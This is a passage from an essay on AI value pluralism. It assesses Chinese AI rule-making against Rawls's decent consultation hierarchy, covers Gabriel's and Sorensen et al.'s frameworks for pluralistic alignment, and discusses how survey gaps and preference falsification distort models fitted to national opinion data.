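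### Chinese comment periods by Rawls's standard

Rawls's conditions are more demanding than they first appear:

| Condition | Comment on Chinese AI rules | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers consult all groups | Anyone can email the CAC, but it chooses whom to meet | Partly |
| Everyone belongs to a group with a representative body | Delivery riders and adults with AI companions had no such body | No |
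| Each body includes people who share the group's interests | Companies speak for themselves; no consumer or worker group helped draft TC260's standard | Mainly for companies |
| People may dissent | Critics can write in, but censors deleted public criticism of the network identity | Partly |
| Rulers weigh what each group says | Some drafts changed a great deal, but nobody outside can see why | Unclear |
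| Officials give a conscientious reply | The CAC publishes neither comments nor answers to them | No |
| Dissenters can renew their protest | There is usually only one round of comment | Hardly |
| Officials defend the rules in court | Commenters cannot challenge a regulation in court | No |
| The society's priorities fit into fair, explicit terms of cooperation | The priorities are public, but not what the state owes people who reject them | Partly |

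The condition on dissent is the most debatable. Rawls also confined dissent to a basic framework, so a defender of the Chinese system could say that core socialist values are China's framework. But Rawls's dissenters can use the framework to challenge the government's reading of it, as the women of Kazanistan did. Democracy is one of the twelve core socialist values, so a commenter could argue that chatbots must discuss foreign elections candidly. In Kazanistan, an official would have to answer that argument on its merits.

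The missing reply would be much easier to correct than the lack of representation, because a body that could speak for riders on algorithms could also speak for them on wages and organise a strike.

Rawls noted that rulers have often consulted people to secure a pledge of loyalty or to measure the strength of the opposition. These purposes are close to those that the display and information views attribute to Chinese consultation. A government could do either very well without having a decent consultation hierarchy.

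However, Rawls was judging whole societies. A defender of China could say that people's congresses and the rest of what China calls whole-process people's democracy supply what the CAC's procedure lacks. The human rights conditions also come first, and they depend on much more than AI rules. The failures in the table don't settle whether China is a decent society in Rawls's sense, but they make its AI comment periods poor evidence that it is. Rawls had a separate category, "benevolent absolutism", for societies that honour most human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions, and he did not count these as well-ordered.

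### Fair principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, adapted Rawls's ideas to AI. He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than look for the one true morality and build it into machines. Even if somebody found that morality, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and the machines would impose it on them.

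Gabriel saw the appeal of aligning AI with each society's own principles of justice, provided they have "the right kind of support". But he denied that "whoever happens to govern a territory" thereby gains the right to decide how people use AI there. Some practices are oppressive even when they are popular. Societies with incompatible principles may also conflict, and AI may be too global a technology to divide neatly by country. The spread of open-weight models has since strengthened this last point.

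Gabriel proposed three ways to find shared principles. One starts from human rights, which people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended for their own reasons. But a right not to suffer violence, which has wide support, gives a chatbot very little guidance on most questions. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

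Another way to choose rules for AI is to ask what people would want behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own beliefs or position. Gabriel thought they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep control of it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. They seem unlikely to let officials decide what chatbots may say about history, since any of them might turn out to be a historian who disagrees with the officials. Someone who greatly feared disorder might still accept some limits.

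The last way is to combine people's views, by voting or some other method. Theorists have proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies every condition one would reasonably want. Gabriel also asks whether individuals or states should vote. In the example, if one state's rulers impose B, a vote by states is a tie, while a vote by individuals favours A by 120 to 80. China's 2025 action plan favours the United Nations, which represents states, as the main channel for global governance.

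Agreement on principles can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but large differences in what people meant by them. *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) found many of the same principles in China's draft rules on generative AI, along with an obvious intention to strengthen state control. It concluded that such principles can protect authoritarian states just as easily as democratic ones, depending on institutions and oversight.

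### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Computer scientists have tried to define pluralism precisely enough to measure it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds:

- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
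- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a religion or a school of philosophy.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60 percent of the population say A, so does the model, 60 percent of the time.

In the two-state example, an Overton pluralistic chatbot would explain both A and B to everyone. A steerable one could give all 200 people the answer they prefer. A distributional one would do surprisingly badly if each person asked it once. The 120 people who prefer A would hear A 60 percent of the time, and the 80 who prefer B would hear B 40 percent of the time:

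(120 × 0.6) + (80 × 0.4) = 104

That is fewer than the 120 that always answering A would satisfy. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional kind mainly for other purposes, such as simulating a population or trying out a survey.

Each kind lets whoever controls the model influence which views it expresses. Under their definition, an answer is reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or many people would agree with it, but developers may impose further restrictions, for safety for example. A state could use such restrictions to remove political views, and the model would still present every remaining answer. Somebody must also decide which perspectives users may choose and which population a model should match.

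The ordinary training that turns models into helpful assistants seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and its distance from Japanese people's answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Americans and Japanese people were only 0.26 apart, closer to each other than either group was to the model, even before the training. These models are old, but the comparison is a reason not to treat foreign values as the only threat to pluralism.

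### Fitting models to national surveys

An obvious remedy is to make models match what people in each country say. Researchers mostly rely on the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covered 66 countries between 2018 and 2023. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 of its questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center to make GlobalOpinionQA, now a standard test. *CultureLLM* (2024) uses answers from the World Values Survey as seed data for training models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) treats the survey's results as "ground-truth" to judge how representative a model is.

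This works only as well as the survey does, and interviewers did not ask the same questions in every country. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the Chinese data, lists the questions put to 3,036 people in 2018. They include how important democracy is, how democratically China is governed and whether people have confidence in the government. But the list skips from question 223 to question 235, and one of the missing questions is how often votes are counted fairly. Interviewers did ask that question in Kyrgyzstan and, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Kazakhstan, in Kazakhstan too.

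The catalogue gives no reason for the gap. Officials may have objected to the questions, or the researchers may have thought they made little sense in a country without competitive national elections. The list has other gaps, so not every omission is necessarily political, but the effect on a model is the same whatever the reason.

Durmus and colleagues score a model by averaging how similar its answers are to a country's, over the questions that people there answered. Suppose a model averages 0.8 on 90 of these questions and would average 0.3 on ten more that nobody asked there. It scores 0.8, but it would score 0.75 on all 100. A developer trying to raise the score would have no reason to work on the ten unasked questions.

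Surveys cause a different problem when people can't answer freely. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people tell an interviewer they have confidence in the government, but only 60 really do. A model that matched the survey perfectly would express confidence 90 percent of the time and leave out 30 of the 40 sceptics. Using such a model would give sceptics another reason to keep quiet.

The distortion can also differ between groups. USC Dornsife describes list experiments in which Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that ethnic minorities in China conceal their views of Xi Jinping more than Han Chinese do. Direct questions made minorities appear more supportive of Xi than Han Chinese, but indirect questions showed Han support to be about 20 percentage points higher. If a developer used direct answers to teach a model how minorities differ from the majority, the model would get the difference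 backwards. The researchers want scholars to stop using direct questions to measure public opinion in repressive countries, but these AI datasets use more or less the same method.

Discarding all the data would be excessive, because the Chinese answers on whether children should learn thrift or good manners are probably as reliable as those from other countries. But AI rules restrict models most on political subjects, where the survey is least reliable.

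A model can reduce a country's people to a stereotype even when a good survey has recorded their differences. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent, though only about 31 percent of Russians surveyed had chosen that answer. More of them, 42 percent, found it acceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.5 percent.

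### Asking people directly

Developers could instead recruit people to help decide how a model should behave. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes efforts to draw principles from representative samples of a society or from the communities AI affects most. It also warns that when developers pool everyone's ratings, the majority can drown out the rest.

A representative sample can easily include too few members of a small group to measure their opinions reliably. In a sample of about 3,000, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have around 30 members, and an estimate of their opinion could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. Language is another obstacle. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's population, according to *On the Alignment of Large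 Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In China, which has 1.4 billion people, that threshold is about 210 million native speakers, far more than any minority language has.

Researchers can deliberately recruit more people from small groups, but must then decide how much their views should count. Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling a "jury" of individuals and choosing openly how to combine their judgements. Suppose that rule A is worth 10 points to each of 60 people and 2 points to each of the other 40, while B is worth 6 and 7 points respectively. These are the results:

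| | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 6.8 | 2 |
| Rule B | 6.4 | 6 |

A jury that maximises the average chooses A, and one that protects the worst-off person chooses B. This is the case where a ruler could fairly impose B on a majority. The calculation doesn't determine which method is right, but it makes the choice explicit so people can argue about it.

Exiles could help where people at home are afraid to speak. National surveys such as the World Values Survey sample a country's residents, so they miss exiles. Exiles can describe objections that censors have removed and suggest questions that no domestic pollster would ask. But people who leave often differ from those who stay in politics, wealth and education. Their answers are good evidence that a view exists but don't reliably show how common it is. Those answers would therefore be more useful for building an Overton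 pluralistic model than a distributional one.

Questioning people inside an authoritarian state puts them at risk. List experiments are safer, but they can't supply the individual judgements a jury needs. Foreign researchers could collect answers anonymously online, but they would probably reach educated and well-connected people first, and a government could still treat participation as disloyalty.

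### Letting users choose

Steerable models avoid some of these problems because people can state their own preferences and nobody has to estimate a national average. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates this approach with "user sovereignty", and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods for fitting a model to a person or group using little information about them. Steerable models would suit many matters that Chinese rules now settle for everyone, such as how affectionate a chatbot may be with an adult.

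It works less well if users choose by group. A user who asks for a "Russian" or "Muslim" perspective may get a caricature, as in the question about unmarried couples. Stating particular values should help, though most people would find listing them tedious.

Users can also choose only among the options a company or state allows. A Chinese company, for example, could not lawfully offer a setting that ignores core socialist values. Most accounts in China are tied to a real identity, so a service that remembered each person's political preferences would also keep a record of dissenters. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids creating that record, but requires equipment and skill that most people don't have.

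Some rules can't vary from person to person. A city can't use facial recognition only on the residents who approve of it, whereas a chatbot can give one user a religious answer and another a secular one. A delivery company could let customers choose how long to wait, but its riders would still share one algorithm. Rules like these can't achieve the total of 200 satisfied people, and someone has to decide for everybody.
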